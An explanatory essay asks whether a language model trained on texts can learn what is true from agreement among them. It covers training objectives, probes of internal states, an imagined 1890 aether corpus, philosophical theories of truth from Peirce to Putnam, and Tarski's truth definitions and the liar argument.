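# Can a language model learn what is true from agreement among its training texts?

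## What is a machine's truth judgement, and what could it be learned from?

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. It can write a whole answer by repeatedly picking a word, adding it to the text and estimating again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. People routinely ask these systems whether something is true, such as whether a quotation is genuine or whether two medicines are safe together. A model's truth judgement is its classification of a statement as true or false.

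A language model learns mostly from texts, which record what people have said, and what people say is not always true. This raises the question of whether a model that calls a claim "true" can ever do more than report what its texts agree on. Philosophers asked a similar question about people long before language models existed, and logicians have worked out many of the conditions that a definition of truth must meet.

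### How developers train a language model

Training begins with a corpus, the body of texts from which the model learns. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual size at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, a token being a word or a chunk of one. In the first stage, pretraining, the program works through the corpus with a single task, which is to predict each token from the tokens before it. *PretrainRL* (2026), a paper on factual errors in language models, gives the standard formula for the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

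$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D} \sum_{i} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i};\, \theta)$$

Here D is the corpus, x is a text from it, x_i is the token at position i, x_{<i} is the tokens before that position, and θ is the model's adjustable numbers. The penalty at each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training repeatedly adjusts θ in small steps to lower the average penalty.

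Every quantity in the formula is either a piece of text or the probability of one, so nothing in it refers to truth. Suppose a phrase appears many times in the corpus, and the next word is A a fraction f of the time and B otherwise. If the model gives A the probability q, its average penalty on that word is −f log q − (1−f) log(1−q), which is smallest when q equals f. So if 95 texts in 100 continue with A, the ideal prediction is 95% for A, whether A is true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) likewise points out that statements in the corpus carry no "true/false" labels and that the model gets only examples of fluent language. The research paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adds that the corpus "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". It also proves that, under fairly general conditions, a model fitted to a corpus will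 generate some errors even when the corpus contains none.

Pretraining can still teach a model facts. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France makes many sentences easier to predict, and *PretrainRL* gives this as the reason models learn so many facts from a task that doesn't explicitly require them. The calculation above also assumes that the same phrase is repeated many times, whereas most sentences a model has to predict are new, and it can predict them only by applying patterns from other contexts. Some of those patterns may well depend on what is true, though the formula doesn't guarantee this.

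After pretraining, a model does little except continue text. In Lambert's example, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, given the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was", supplies George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. The second stage, post-training, teaches the model to answer questions. According to Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024), the model generates several responses to a prompt, and human reviewers evaluate them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. In the typical process Lambert describes, developers then train a second model to predict which of two responses a reviewer would prefer, though much of the feedback now comes from AI rather than people. They tune the language model to score well with that predictor, with a penalty for becoming too different from the original model. Where a program can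 check an answer, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, developers can reward correct answers without using the predictor.

Post-training therefore does take some account of truth, but reviewers rate accuracy by what they believe to be accurate, and automatic checking works much better for mathematics and code than for history or medicine. Lambert thinks post-training has mostly drawn out what the model already learned in pretraining, though he leaves open whether long runs of reinforcement learning (training by reward) also teach it new abilities. If he is right, the corpus remains the main possible basis for a truth judgement about an ordinary factual claim.

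### Three places to read a truth judgement

The obvious way to find out how a model judges a statement is to ask it whether the statement is true. Researchers can also compare the probabilities the model assigned to answering "true" and "false". A third method uses the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes between reading the question and producing the next word. Researchers collect these states for many statements they have already labelled true or false, and fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart.

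The two readings can disagree. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested two older models and found that probes were somewhat more accurate than the probabilities the models gave to their answers. In most of the disagreements, one of the readings was uncertain. Confident contradictions were rare in two of the three sets of questions.

A more recent paper, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), takes all three readings of the same small model. In 1,200 trials, the model had to judge whether a conclusion followed from some premises, answering YES or NO. The conclusion was valid in half the trials, and in the other half a single change of meaning had made it invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. Its probabilities, however, favoured YES more strongly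 when the conclusion was valid. When one valid and one invalid conclusion were paired at random, the valid one had the stronger lean towards YES about 89% of the time. A probe, tested on logical structures absent from its training data, ranked such pairs correctly about 96% of the time. The fault in the model's answers lay in the cut-off between YES and NO. YES was more probable on every trial, but by different margins, and moving the cut-off, a single number, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

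That result is about logical validity in a very small model, and a larger model from the same family scored 93% with its plain answers. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, leaving nothing for the conclusion to follow from, a probe could still order about 82% of the pairs correctly. Some of what looked like a judgement of validity was therefore a judgement of how plausible the sentence sounded by itself, and plausibility is much closer than validity to "what texts usually say".

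The probabilities seem to miss more of what the internal states hold on questions of fact than on questions of logic. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three mid-sized models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or whom somebody married. They measured how often each reading ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. The probe did better than every score based on probabilities, with an average relative improvement of 40%, ranging from 14% for one model to 57% for another. A badly placed cut-off, which Villuri and colleagues suspect explains much of what researchers call hidden knowledge, can't fully explain this gap, because ranking answers doesn't involve a cut-off. A claim about what a model "judges true" is incomplete unless it specifies which reading was used.

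### A corpus from 1890

In a corpus that stopped at about 1890, nearly every physics text would say that light travels through an aether, much as sound travels through air. The aether was thought to be an invisible substance that filled all of space.

These would be sensible texts. One would be *Ether*, an article in the ninth edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* by James Clerk Maxwell, the physicist who developed the electromagnetic theory of light. His argument starts from interference. When the two halves of a split beam of light meet again after travelling paths of slightly different length, they cancel in places and leave darkness. Maxwell reasons that two bodies cannot annihilate each other, so light must be a process going on in a substance rather than a substance itself. He then calculates how dense and rigid that substance would have to be. *The Modern Theory of Light*, a popular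 account reprinted by HackerNoon, puts the idea more bluntly: "Waves we cannot have unless they be waves in something". In the early 1900s *The Ether and Ponderable Matter*, a chapter in a history of science, still quoted Maxwell's verdict that there was "no doubt" the ether existed, and said that the authoritative physicists of the day accepted it without exception.

The corpus would also contain some evidence against the aether. Maxwell reports that he tried to detect the earth's motion through it by sending light through prisms, first along the direction of that motion and then against it, and got only negative results. He calls the state of the aether near the earth "very far as yet from being settled by experiment". In 1887 the American physicists Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared the speed of light along the earth's motion with its speed at right angles, and found no significant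 difference. By the 1920s most scientists had abandoned the aether, and in modern physics light needs no medium to cross empty space. In this corpus, the best-informed people of the time agree, for good reasons, on something false, and very little of the text is evidence against it.

### What "consensus" can mean

On the aether, it matters whose agreement we mean. The simplest kind is the consensus in the data, which is the claim that most of the relevant texts make. This is the only kind that is counted directly in the pretraining formula, so a much-reprinted article has more weight than a careful one that few people copied. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites earlier work in which imbalance in the data makes a false continuation more probable than the correct one, particularly where the correct fact is rare or the texts word it inconsistently.

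Agreement among experts is different from agreement among the texts in a corpus, because a corpus also contains newspapers, novels and letters, and texts that repeat a popular myth can easily outnumber the experts' corrections. In 1890, experts and the wider body of texts happened to agree that the aether existed.

Some philosophers, including the American Charles Sanders Peirce, have tied truth to a more distant agreement, the one investigators would reach if they kept inquiring for long enough. No corpus contains this agreement, since much of it lies in the future. It can also differ from the consensus at a given time. Physicists in 1890 agreed that the aether existed, but the eventual agreement appears to be that it does not.

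Lastly, "agreement" can mean that several models agree with each other. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) uses the word in this sense. It studies whether a model's internal states carry information about the correctness of its own answers that another model's states lack. Across all questions, it found little sign of such information. On the questions where models disagreed, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for factual knowledge, but still none for mathematical reasoning. Agreement among the models had hidden this advantage. Agreement can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Ten models trained on the 1890 corpus would presumably all endorse the aether, so asking all ten would add almost nothing to asking one.

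### Definition, criterion and evidence

Even once the sense of consensus is fixed, people who say that truth "comes from" agreement may mean that agreement is the definition of truth, a criterion for it, or evidence of it. Gold illustrates the difference. By definition, gold consists of atoms with 79 protons. The assayer's acid test is a criterion, a way of telling gold from other metals that can occasionally go wrong. A yellow gleam is evidence, which makes it more likely that a metal is gold but isn't enough to justify buying it as gold.

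Expert agreement about the aether shows how these roles differ. If agreement defines truth, then it was true in 1890 that light travels through an aether, and this later became false even though light had not changed. If agreement is a criterion, the physicists of 1890 applied a reasonable test and got a wrong result. If it is evidence, their agreement gave a reader at the time some reason to believe in the aether, which Michelson and Morley's measurement could in principle outweigh. Much confusion comes from failing to separate these roles. Showing that a model gets most things right by following agreement would show that agreement is good evidence, and perhaps a usable criterion, but would not settle whether agreement defines truth.

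### Two senses of "inductive"

Someone might still hope that a model could reach truth by induction from agreement. The word "induction" also has two meanings. One is inductive generalisation, which means inferring a rule from a finite number of cases. For example, every piece of copper that anyone has tested conducts electricity, so we infer that all copper does. The next piece could, in principle, prove the rule wrong.

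Logicians also use "inductive" for a kind of definition, though its other name, "recursive", is less confusing. Such a definition starts with simple cases and adds rules that generate the rest. For example, your parents are your ancestors, any parent of an ancestor of yours is also your ancestor, and nobody else is. These clauses determine whether each person who has ever lived is your ancestor. Observation could not refute them, because they define "ancestor" rather than make a guess about ancestors.

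This leaves two questions. In the sense of generalisation, can a model use finitely many texts that mostly agree to learn a rule that sorts new statements by whether they are true, even where the texts agree on something false? In the recursive sense, can agreement determine the truth of the simplest sentences, so that rules for words like "not", "and" and "every" then determine the truth of all the others?

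The aether is a problem for both. For most statements in the 1890 corpus, the rules "what the texts agree on" and "what is so" give the same verdict, so a learner can't use those statements to tell the two rules apart. A recursive definition that took the aether's existence as one of its simple truths would pass that mistake on to every longer sentence built from it.

A model trained on that corpus would have seen Maxwell's case for the aether many times, and the failure to detect motion through it perhaps a handful of times. When asked, it might answer that light needs a medium, while its probabilities showed uncertainty or its internal states separated the claim from well-tested ones. Or its answer, probabilities and internal states might all support the aether with no sign of doubt. Researchers now train models only on old texts, so this can be tested. But anyone probing such a model has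 to decide beforehand whether the labels "true" and "false" should come from 1890 or from today.

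## Could truth simply be what people agree on?

Hardly any philosopher has held that agreement alone makes a claim true. Several have held that truth is a better kind of agreement, such as the agreement investigators would reach after enough work, or after a discussion in which nobody was silenced. If agreement alone were enough, it would be easy to choose the labels for a model trained on texts from before 1890. People agreed then that light travels through an aether, so the statement would have been true in 1890 and should be labelled true.

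The oldest appeal to agreement is to universal consent, or *consensus gentium*. In Cicero's dialogue *On the Nature of the Gods*, an Epicurean speaker argues that gods must exist because every people believes in them. He uses agreement as a criterion of truth, a proof of something that would hold anyway. If agreement were instead the definition of truth, a claim could stop being true while the thing it describes stayed the same, which was also the trouble with the aether. Sankey, in *Putnam's Internal Realism in Retrospect*, repeats an example from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam: it may once have been reasonable to accept that the earth is flat, but that was never true unless the earth has since changed shape. A government could also create truths by persuading or frightening enough people into agreement. And the definition seems to be false by its own standard, since most people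 don't agree that truth is agreement.

A defender of this view can reply that the flat earth was true for the people who believed in it and the round earth is true for us, but then nobody ever corrects a mistake. The physicists who gave up the aether would have swapped one truth for another, and their predecessors, who agreed that it existed, would have had nothing to find out about whether it did.

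### Peirce's final opinion

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Charles Sanders Peirce defines truth as "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", a much stricter standard than current majority opinion. He starts from the rule that we fully understand a concept by working out what observable effects we expect from the things it applies to. Calling a stone hard, for instance, means expecting that few other substances will scratch it. Real things affect us by causing beliefs, so Peirce asks what distinguishes true beliefs from false ones, and answers that investigators end up sharing the true ones. One of his examples is the speed of light, which investigators measure using the transits of Venus, the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, or laboratory methods. Their figures differ at first but converge as each investigator improves his technique.

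Peirce anticipated the flat-earth objection. He wrote that human perversity might lead everyone to accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasts. The proposition would still be false, because investigation carried far enough would have led to a different conclusion, and a later species with the ability and the will to investigate would eventually reach it. So even permanent, unanimous agreement doesn't establish truth unless inquiry produced it.

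Lost facts give Peirce more trouble. He mentions forgotten details of history and the lost books of the ancients, and replies that we can't say that any particular meaningful question would stay unanswered after enough investigation. He points out that few people had expected anyone to learn what the stars are made of. But we can still study starlight, whereas a page that burned two thousand years ago may have left no trace. Klemick's *Constitution, Causation, and the Final Opinion* quotes Peirce taking a stricter position in 1905, that if opinion on a question would never settle, however favourable the circumstances, the question has no true answer. This position is consistent, but it implies that there may be no truth about how many words were on the burned page, even though somebody wrote them.

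Peirce may not have meant to define truth. Some commentators, including Cheryl Misak and Christopher Hookway, take him to be describing what we commit ourselves to expect when we call a belief true. On their reading, truth leads to agreement. Klemick thinks Peirce meant that truth consists in the final opinion, but acknowledges that this creates a problem. Peirce also wrote that investigators converge because real things act on their senses. If being real is just being what investigators converge on, it is hard to see how a thing's reality could explain the convergence. Klemick answers that Peirce never thought causal powers explained anything. On this view, saying that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power only means that people regularly sleep after taking it. This makes Peirce consistent, but it gives up the explanation most people would find obvious, that measurements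 of the speed of light agree because light has a certain speed.

Texts of the essay also differ on whether convergence is a "great law", as Wright (2000) quotes the passage in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, or a "great hope". The difference matters because inquiry's failure to settle some questions would disprove a law that it settles them all, but wouldn't rule out the hope that it will.

### Agreement under ideal conditions

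The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas tied truth to agreement reached through discussion, rather than through a long investigation as Peirce had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jürgen Habermas* quotes a 1971 text in which the truth condition of a proposition is "the potential assent of all others". The assent has to come from a suitable discussion. He later listed the most important conditions for such a discussion: nobody with something relevant to contribute is left out, everyone has an equal voice, the participants are honest with each other and with themselves, and nothing in the procedure coerces them. Real discussions rarely meet all these conditions, and nobody can ever prove that one has.

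Such a discussion could still reach a false conclusion. Free, equal and honest physicists might well have agreed in 1880 that the aether existed, because the experiment that gave the strongest evidence against it had not yet taken place. Habermas could require the discussion to continue until all the evidence was in, but then his theory would rely mostly on the evidence rather than on agreement. He soon gave up the theory. Ueda (2020), in *Kantian Pragmatism and the Habermasian Anti-Deflationist Account of Truth*, quotes his later view that truth "transcends justification", meaning that even our best-supported claims can turn out wrong. Rorty (2003), in a review of *Truth and Justification*, quotes him asking for a concept of truth that "connects the result of successful justification with something in the objective world".

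Habermas continued to define moral rightness as idealised consensus, because he thought moral norms, unlike factual claims, have no independent objects to match. Whether or not he was right about morality, agreement can more plausibly make a claim true when there is nothing beyond agreement for the claim to be about.

Putnam's version, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), was that "truth is an idealization of rational acceptability". A statement is true if we would be justified in accepting it under ideal conditions for finding out. He compared these conditions to a frictionless surface, which physicists reason about though they never have one. On this view, the claim that the earth is flat was once rationally acceptable but never true. According to Sankey, the idea attracted Putnam because it ruled out a view he was arguing against, that a theory could pass every test anyone might set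 and still be false.

In 1990 he added that he had never imagined one ideal situation for answering every question. He wrote that a very good situation for judging whether there is a chair in his study is to be in the study with the light on, sober and with working eyes, and to look. This is more down to earth, but it doesn't explain what makes a situation good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primitivist Theories of Truth* reports Ernest Sosa's objection that such theories explain truth through rationality and justification, which are themselves naturally explained as ways of getting at the truth. Good eyesight, for example, is good for judging chairs because it tends to give the right answer. The paper *Què és «veritat» en el realisme intern?* objects instead that justification always depends on a context, and that idealising it cannot remove this dependence.

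Putnam abandoned the theory in the early 1990s. In lectures published in 1994, he discussed Lizzie Borden, whom a Massachusetts jury acquitted in 1893 of killing her father and stepmother. In his view, the claim that she murdered them could be true although no one will ever be able to prove it, and what would make it true is that she did it. There is nothing mysterious in believing that some killers are never found out. According to Toro (2015), in *Is Putnam's Internal Realism Solipsistic?*, Putnam also came to reject his old view as solipsistic, as if it confined each thinker to their own experience. Toro thinks this charge is mistaken, but the objection from the Borden case doesn't depend on it.

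### Is it true that there is a consensus?

If a claim is true when people agree on it, then to find out whether it is true, we have to find out whether people agree. Whether it is true that they agree depends, by the same definition, on whether people agree that they agree, and so on without end. The German logician Gottlob Frege used this kind of argument against every definition of truth. If truth is having some characteristic C, then to learn whether a claim is true, we must learn whether it has C. Frege assumed that this requires first learning whether it is true that the claim has C, which requires learning whether that second claim has C, and so on. Nobody can finish such a series, yet people do sometimes find out what is true, so Frege concluded that truth probably has no definition.

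The doubtful step is the claim that we must first establish that the sentence "people agree" is true in order to find out whether they do. A pollster finds out by asking people. She doesn't have to establish beforehand that the sentence is true, although it is true exactly when they agree.

Even with the problem about finding out solved, a consensus theory must still explain what makes it true that people agree. Suppose everyone in a village agrees that the well is safe. If their agreement is a fact whether or not anybody has an opinion about it, then at least one truth doesn't consist in agreement. If it is a fact only because the villagers also agree that they agree, they need infinitely many opinions, each about the one before. The ideal theories do somewhat better, since ideal investigators could presumably recognise their own agreement at any level. But defenders of these theories still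 have to explain what makes it true that investigators *would* agree. Peirce wrote that reality depends on "the real fact that investigation is destined to lead" to a belief in it, and the same question arises about that fact.

### Truths that nobody could know

Theories that tie truth to ideal investigation seem to imply that every truth is knowable. In 1963 the American logician Frederic Fitch published an argument that this modest-looking principle has an absurd consequence. Write Kp for "somebody, at some time, knows that p", and ◇ for "it is possible that". The principle is then

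$$p \rightarrow \Diamond K p$$

for every statement p. The argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose there is a truth p that nobody ever knows. Then the longer statement "p, and nobody ever knows that p" is true.
2. By the principle, somebody could know that longer statement.
3. Anyone who knew it would know both halves, and so would know that p.
4. Whatever anyone knows is true. So the second half would be true as well, and nobody would ever know that p.
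5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. Nobody could know the longer statement, whatever step 2 says.
6. So the supposition in step 1 was false. For every truth, somebody at some time knows it.

Suppose the burned page held an even number of words and nobody ever counted them. A reader could have counted them while the page existed, so this isn't the earlier difficulty about facts beyond recovery. But no reader could have known both that the number was even and that nobody would ever know it, because knowing the first would have made the second false.

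One reply drops the assumption that every statement is either true or false. Michael Dummett held that anyone who ties truth to what we can know isn't entitled to that assumption, and Wright uses the point to defend Peirce's theory against a similar problem that Putnam had raised. Without the assumption, step 6 no longer follows, but we can still derive that there is no truth that nobody ever knows, which is hardly easier to believe. Another reply limits the principle to statements that don't mention whether anybody knows them. That blocks the contradiction but leaves some truths outside the theory, so truth in general can no longer consist in knowability.

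The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga found a different flaw, which Wright restates in general form. If a statement is true exactly when investigators would believe it under ideal conditions, this definition of truth must also apply to the statement "conditions are ideal". Under ideal conditions that statement would be true, so investigators would believe it. But by the definition, any statement they would believe under ideal conditions is true, so conditions are already ideal. Putnam's later version, with different conditions for each question, avoids this as long as the conditions for judging a statement are never also the right ones for judging whether those conditions hold. Wright asks whether we can be certain that they never are.

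### Statements that agree with each other

Coherence theories define truth by agreement among beliefs rather than among people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* describes a version in which a belief is true because it belongs to a set of beliefs that fit together. This is supposed to be what truth is, not merely a test for it. The usual argument is that only a belief can justify another belief, so a belief is justified by fitting in with the rest. If a fully justified belief is true, then truth is a matter of fit as well. The British philosopher Harold Joachim, writing in 1906, required far more than freedom from contradiction. He held that, strictly speaking, only one complete whole was true, and that any single judgement was true to a degree.

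Bertrand Russell objected that falsehoods can cohere too. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), he wrote that an imaginative novelist might invent a past for the world that fitted everything we know but was quite unlike the real past. He added that we need the law of contradiction to say that two beliefs clash, so coherence can't be what makes that law true.

A coherence theorist can answer the first point by admitting only beliefs that people actually hold, including those prompted by experience. This excludes the novelist's invented past, since she doesn't believe it. But whether somebody holds a belief is a fact about that person, so the theory now depends on something besides coherence. It can also still allow more than one coherent system. The physics of 1890, which included the aether, was coherent, and capable people believed it based on a great deal of experience.

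### Theories that leave agreement out

Correspondence theories make truth depend on how things are. In the version that Russell and G. E. Moore inspired, the belief that Pavarotti sings is true because it matches a fact in the world, made up of Pavarotti and singing. Critics have long complained that nobody has fully explained this matching, which is much harder to describe for negative or general claims than for the claim about Pavarotti. Correspondence theories still imply that unanimous experts can be wrong, and that their agreement is at most good evidence of truth or a usable criterion for it. Peirce accepted the wording of the correspondence definition but complained that it was merely nominal, with no connection to experience and doubt.

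Deflationary theories hold that there is little to explain about truth. Paul Horwich's version rests on the schema "the proposition that p is true if and only if p", which closely resembles one that the logician Alfred Tarski made famous. On this view, calling a claim true does no more than make the claim. The word is still useful, because it lets us endorse everything a witness said without repeating it. Ueda agrees with Habermas that truth has a larger role than this in the practice of giving reasons, while *Què és «veritat» en el realisme intern?* argues that Putnam's realist intuitions require only a deflationary view. Under the schema, the proposition that light travels through an aether is true if and only if light travels through an aether, regardless of how many people agree that it does.

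### Does a corpus contain the right kind of agreement?

A training corpus is finite and ends at some date. It covers some subjects and languages in depth and others hardly at all, and it contains many copies of some texts. Its authors can't reply to anything written after they stopped writing. Each of these features matters to a different theory.

Universal consent comes closest to treating the majority view of a corpus as truth, but even that theory depends on agreement among people rather than texts. Most people who ever lived left no writing, and an article reprinted in a thousand newspapers is still one person's opinion. Defining truth by the majority of *texts* would require a cruder theory than any of those above, on which printing more copies of a claim could make it truer. Developers commonly remove duplicates before training, so on that theory their software would also change what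 is true. Two models trained on different collections would have different truths about the same light.

Peirce argued in another text that the conclusion investigators finally reach depends entirely on what they observe, and that nobody can discover a wholly new fact by argument without new evidence. A corpus records observations that people have already made. A learner might see more in them than their authors did, and one trained on the 1890 corpus could in principle give Michelson and Morley's result more weight than most physicists then gave it, but it could not repeat the experiment in another season. Copying can also produce agreement that resembles the convergence that impressed Peirce. A hundred textbooks that give the same figure for the speed of light may rely on a hundred measurements or on a single one. A series of corpora from successive decades would be closer to what he had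 in mind, since it would show opinion changing as the measurements improved, but even the latest would not contain the final opinion.

A training corpus meets none of the conditions that Habermas's early theory sets for consensus. People who didn't write, or whose writing nobody digitised, are missing. Reprints give some voices far more weight than others. Advertisements and propaganda aren't honest contributions, and censors have removed some contributions that were. Parts of a corpus come closer to meeting the conditions, such as published exchanges in which critics and authors answer each other, but the majority view needn't have come from those parts. The same shortcomings would stop a corpus from settling questions of moral rightness, even if Habermas was correct to define moral rightness by consensus.

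Putnam's theory gives the majority a more respectable position. Many statements in a corpus come from people who were well placed to judge them, who were in the study and looked at the chair. Where the majority consists of such people, what it says will usually be true, even by Putnam's definition, but because they were well placed rather than because they are many. One witness who looked should outweigh a thousand writers who copied a rumour, so for Putnam the majority view could be a criterion of truth but not its definition.

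Coherence is the only standard here that one could try to apply using the texts alone. But a large corpus constantly contradicts itself, so someone has to select a coherent part of it. That part need not reflect the majority view, because a small group of careful texts can be more consistent than a large, muddled one. There may also be several coherent parts to choose from. A long series of novels set in the same invented country may be more consistent than the history books, and to exclude the novels we would need to know which texts their authors meant as fact.

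On the correspondence and deflationary views, agreement across most of a corpus can be evidence for a claim about light, and perhaps a criterion of its truth, but it can't make the claim true. Both views allow an exception for statements about texts or usage, because the corpus is part of what those statements describe. For example, "Most physics books of 1890 accept the aether" is true because of what those books contain. Similarly, "aether" meant the supposed medium of light because English speakers used the word that way. A model could learn both of these truths from agreement in its texts, but whether the aether exists would remain a separate question.

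## What does Tarski's schema demand, and could a learner meet it?

"Light travels through an aether" is true if and only if light travels through an aether. Correspondence theorists and deflationists both accept sentences like this one, and the Polish logician Alfred Tarski turned them into a test for definitions of truth. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, writes the general pattern as

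$$X \text{ is true if, and only if, } p$$

where a sentence replaces p and a name of that sentence replaces X. Philosophers now call this pattern the T-schema. The easiest way to name a sentence is to put it in quotation marks, so the left side of each instance is about some words, and the right side is about light, or snow, or whatever the words describe. A definition of truth passes Tarski's test if every instance of the schema follows from it.

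Defining truth as the majority view of a corpus fails this test. Under that definition, "Light travels through an aether" is true if and only if most of the texts that address the question agree that it does. The definition and the schema's instance for this sentence together imply that light travels through an aether if and only if most of those texts agree that it does. In the corpus from 1890 most of them do agree, but there is no aether. Anyone who kept the definition would have to give up the schema and accept that the sentence was true even though light did not travel through an aether. Peirce's final opinion does better, because his followers can hold that it will match the facts on every question, but that claim needs a separate argument.

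Although every ordinary instance seems obviously right, the schema isn't a definition of truth. Tarski calls each instance a partial definition, which explains what the truth of one sentence consists in. A full definition must combine the instances for all the sentences of a language, and there are usually infinitely many. Writing "for every x, x is true if and only if x" doesn't achieve this. Kemp (2024) points out in *Quine's Tarskian Angle on Truth* that putting the name of a sentence for x gives "'Snow is white' is true if and only if 'Snow is white'", which ends with a name where the grammar needs a sentence. The schema also doesn't help with Tarski's example "The first sentence written by Plato is true", since nobody knows which sentence to put for p.

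Tarski therefore wanted a single statement of the form "for every x, x is true if and only if …", in which the word "true" doesn't appear after "if and only if". This is easy for a language with only a few sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, one of his 1933 examples simply listed the true sentences of a finite language. Languages with many sentences need a recursive definition, like the one given earlier for "ancestor".

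### A definition for a very small language

Consider a language about the eight planets of the solar system. It has two names, "Venus" and "Mars", and two predicates, "is rocky" and "has a moon". It also has "not", "and", "every", and a variable x that works like a pronoun. Its sentences include "Mars has a moon" and "every x: x is rocky". A speaker can put "not" in front of any sentence any number of times, so the language has infinitely many sentences and no finite list can include them all.

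In *Tarski's theory of truth*, Speaks (2005) defines truth for a series of small languages like this one. If a language has only names, predicates, "not" and "and", a list of the true simple sentences and two rules determine which other sentences are true. "Not A" is true if and only if A isn't true, and "A and B" is true if and only if A is true and B is true.

The word "every" needs something more. "Every x: x is rocky" isn't built from a shorter sentence, because "x is rocky" is neither true nor false until x refers to something. Trying out the names doesn't settle the matter either. "Venus is rocky" and "Mars is rocky" are both true, but Jupiter, which has no name in this language, consists mostly of gas. The definition has to deal with the planets themselves. Tarski did this with a relation called satisfaction, which holds between an object and a phrase like "x has a moon". Informally,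 Jupiter satisfies that phrase because the phrase is true of Jupiter. That explanation uses the word "true", though, so the definition has to build up satisfaction without it:

1. A planet satisfies "x is rocky" if and only if that planet is rocky, and satisfies "x has a moon" if and only if it has a moon.
2. Every planet satisfies "Mars has a moon" if Mars has a moon, and otherwise no planet does. The same goes for the other three combinations of a name and a predicate.
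3. A planet satisfies "not A" if and only if it doesn't satisfy A.
4. A planet satisfies "A and B" if and only if it satisfies A and satisfies B.
5. A planet satisfies "every x: A" if and only if all eight planets satisfy A.
6. A sentence is true if and only if all eight planets satisfy it.

Rule 2 looks odd, but "Mars has a moon" has no variable for a planet to fill, so either every planet satisfies it or none does. A language with several variables would need a list of objects, one for each variable, instead of a single planet.

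Take the sentence "Mars is rocky and not every x: x has a moon". Venus has no moon, so by rule 1 it doesn't satisfy "x has a moon". By rule 5, no planet satisfies "every x: x has a moon", so by rule 3 they all satisfy its negation. Mars is rocky, so by rule 2 all the planets satisfy "Mars is rocky". By rule 4, then, all the planets satisfy the whole sentence, so by rule 6 it is true.

The rules don't include the two astronomical facts this calculation used, that Venus has no moon and that Mars is rocky. On their own, the rules imply only that the sentence is true if and only if Mars is rocky and not every planet has a moon. That is an instance of the T-schema, and the definition implies one for every other sentence of the language too, so it passes Tarski's test without settling which simple sentences are true. Astronomers knew of no moon of Mars until Asaph Hall discovered two in 1877. The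 definition would have been just as good before the discovery, but an astronomer who applied it carefully in 1870 would have called "Mars has a moon" false. Tarski accepted that his definition provides no general criterion of truth, and remarked that many concepts in mathematics and theoretical physics also lack a general criterion for when they apply.

Someone could try to use agreement to supply the simple truths. Rule 1 would then make a planet satisfy "x has a moon" if and only if most texts that address the question agree that it has one. The other rules would work as before, but they would pass any mistake on to more complex formulas. They would also treat a lack of discussion as denial. If no text discusses whether Neptune has a moon, Neptune fails to satisfy "x has a moon", so by rule 3 it satisfies "not x has a moon".

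The results can also conflict with what most of the texts imply about longer sentences. Suppose one text affirms both A and B, a second affirms A and denies B, and a third denies A and affirms B. Two of the three texts support A and two support B, so the rules make "A and B" true, but two of the three imply that it is false. A majority can decide the simple sentences or the longer ones, but in general it can't decide both and still respect the meaning of "and".

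Rules 3 to 5 explain satisfaction for long phrases by satisfaction for shorter ones, so the word "satisfies" appears in its own definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how to remove it. We consider all possible relations between planets and phrases, prove that exactly one of them obeys every rule, and define satisfaction as that relation. Talking about all possible relations of this kind takes set theory or something equally strong, which the small language doesn't have. We therefore need two languages, the object language, whose sentences we call true or false, and a metalanguage, in which we give the definition. Tarski showed that the metalanguage must have a stronger logic than the object language.

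### Why a language can't define its own truth

The language of the planets has no way to refer to its own sentences, but many richer languages do. The language of arithmetic is about numbers, but logicians can give every sentence a code number and then describe operations on sentences as calculations with the codes. Suppose a language can describe its own sentences in this way, follows ordinary logic, and contains only sentences that are either true or false. Suppose it also has a predicate "true" that satisfies the T-schema for all of its own sentences. The following steps then lead to a contradiction.

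1. Take any phrase with a blank in it. Call the sentence we get by writing the phrase's own quotation in the blank its *self-filling*. The self-filling of "___ is short" is "'___ is short' is short".
2. Let D be the phrase "the self-filling of ___ is not true". The language can express D, because it can describe its own sentences and, by supposition, has the word "true".
3. Let λ (lambda) be the self-filling of D. Written out, λ is "the self-filling of 'the self-filling of ___ is not true' is not true".
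4. So λ is a sentence about the self-filling of D, and the self-filling of D is λ. What λ states, then, is that λ is not true.
5. By the T-schema, λ is true if and only if what it states is so.
6. Therefore λ is true if and only if λ is not true.

In symbols, with corner brackets to form the name of a sentence, step 4 gives the left-hand formula and the T-schema gives the right-hand one:

$$\lambda \leftrightarrow \neg\,\mathrm{True}(\ulcorner \lambda \urcorner) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{True}(\ulcorner \lambda \urcorner) \leftrightarrow \lambda$$

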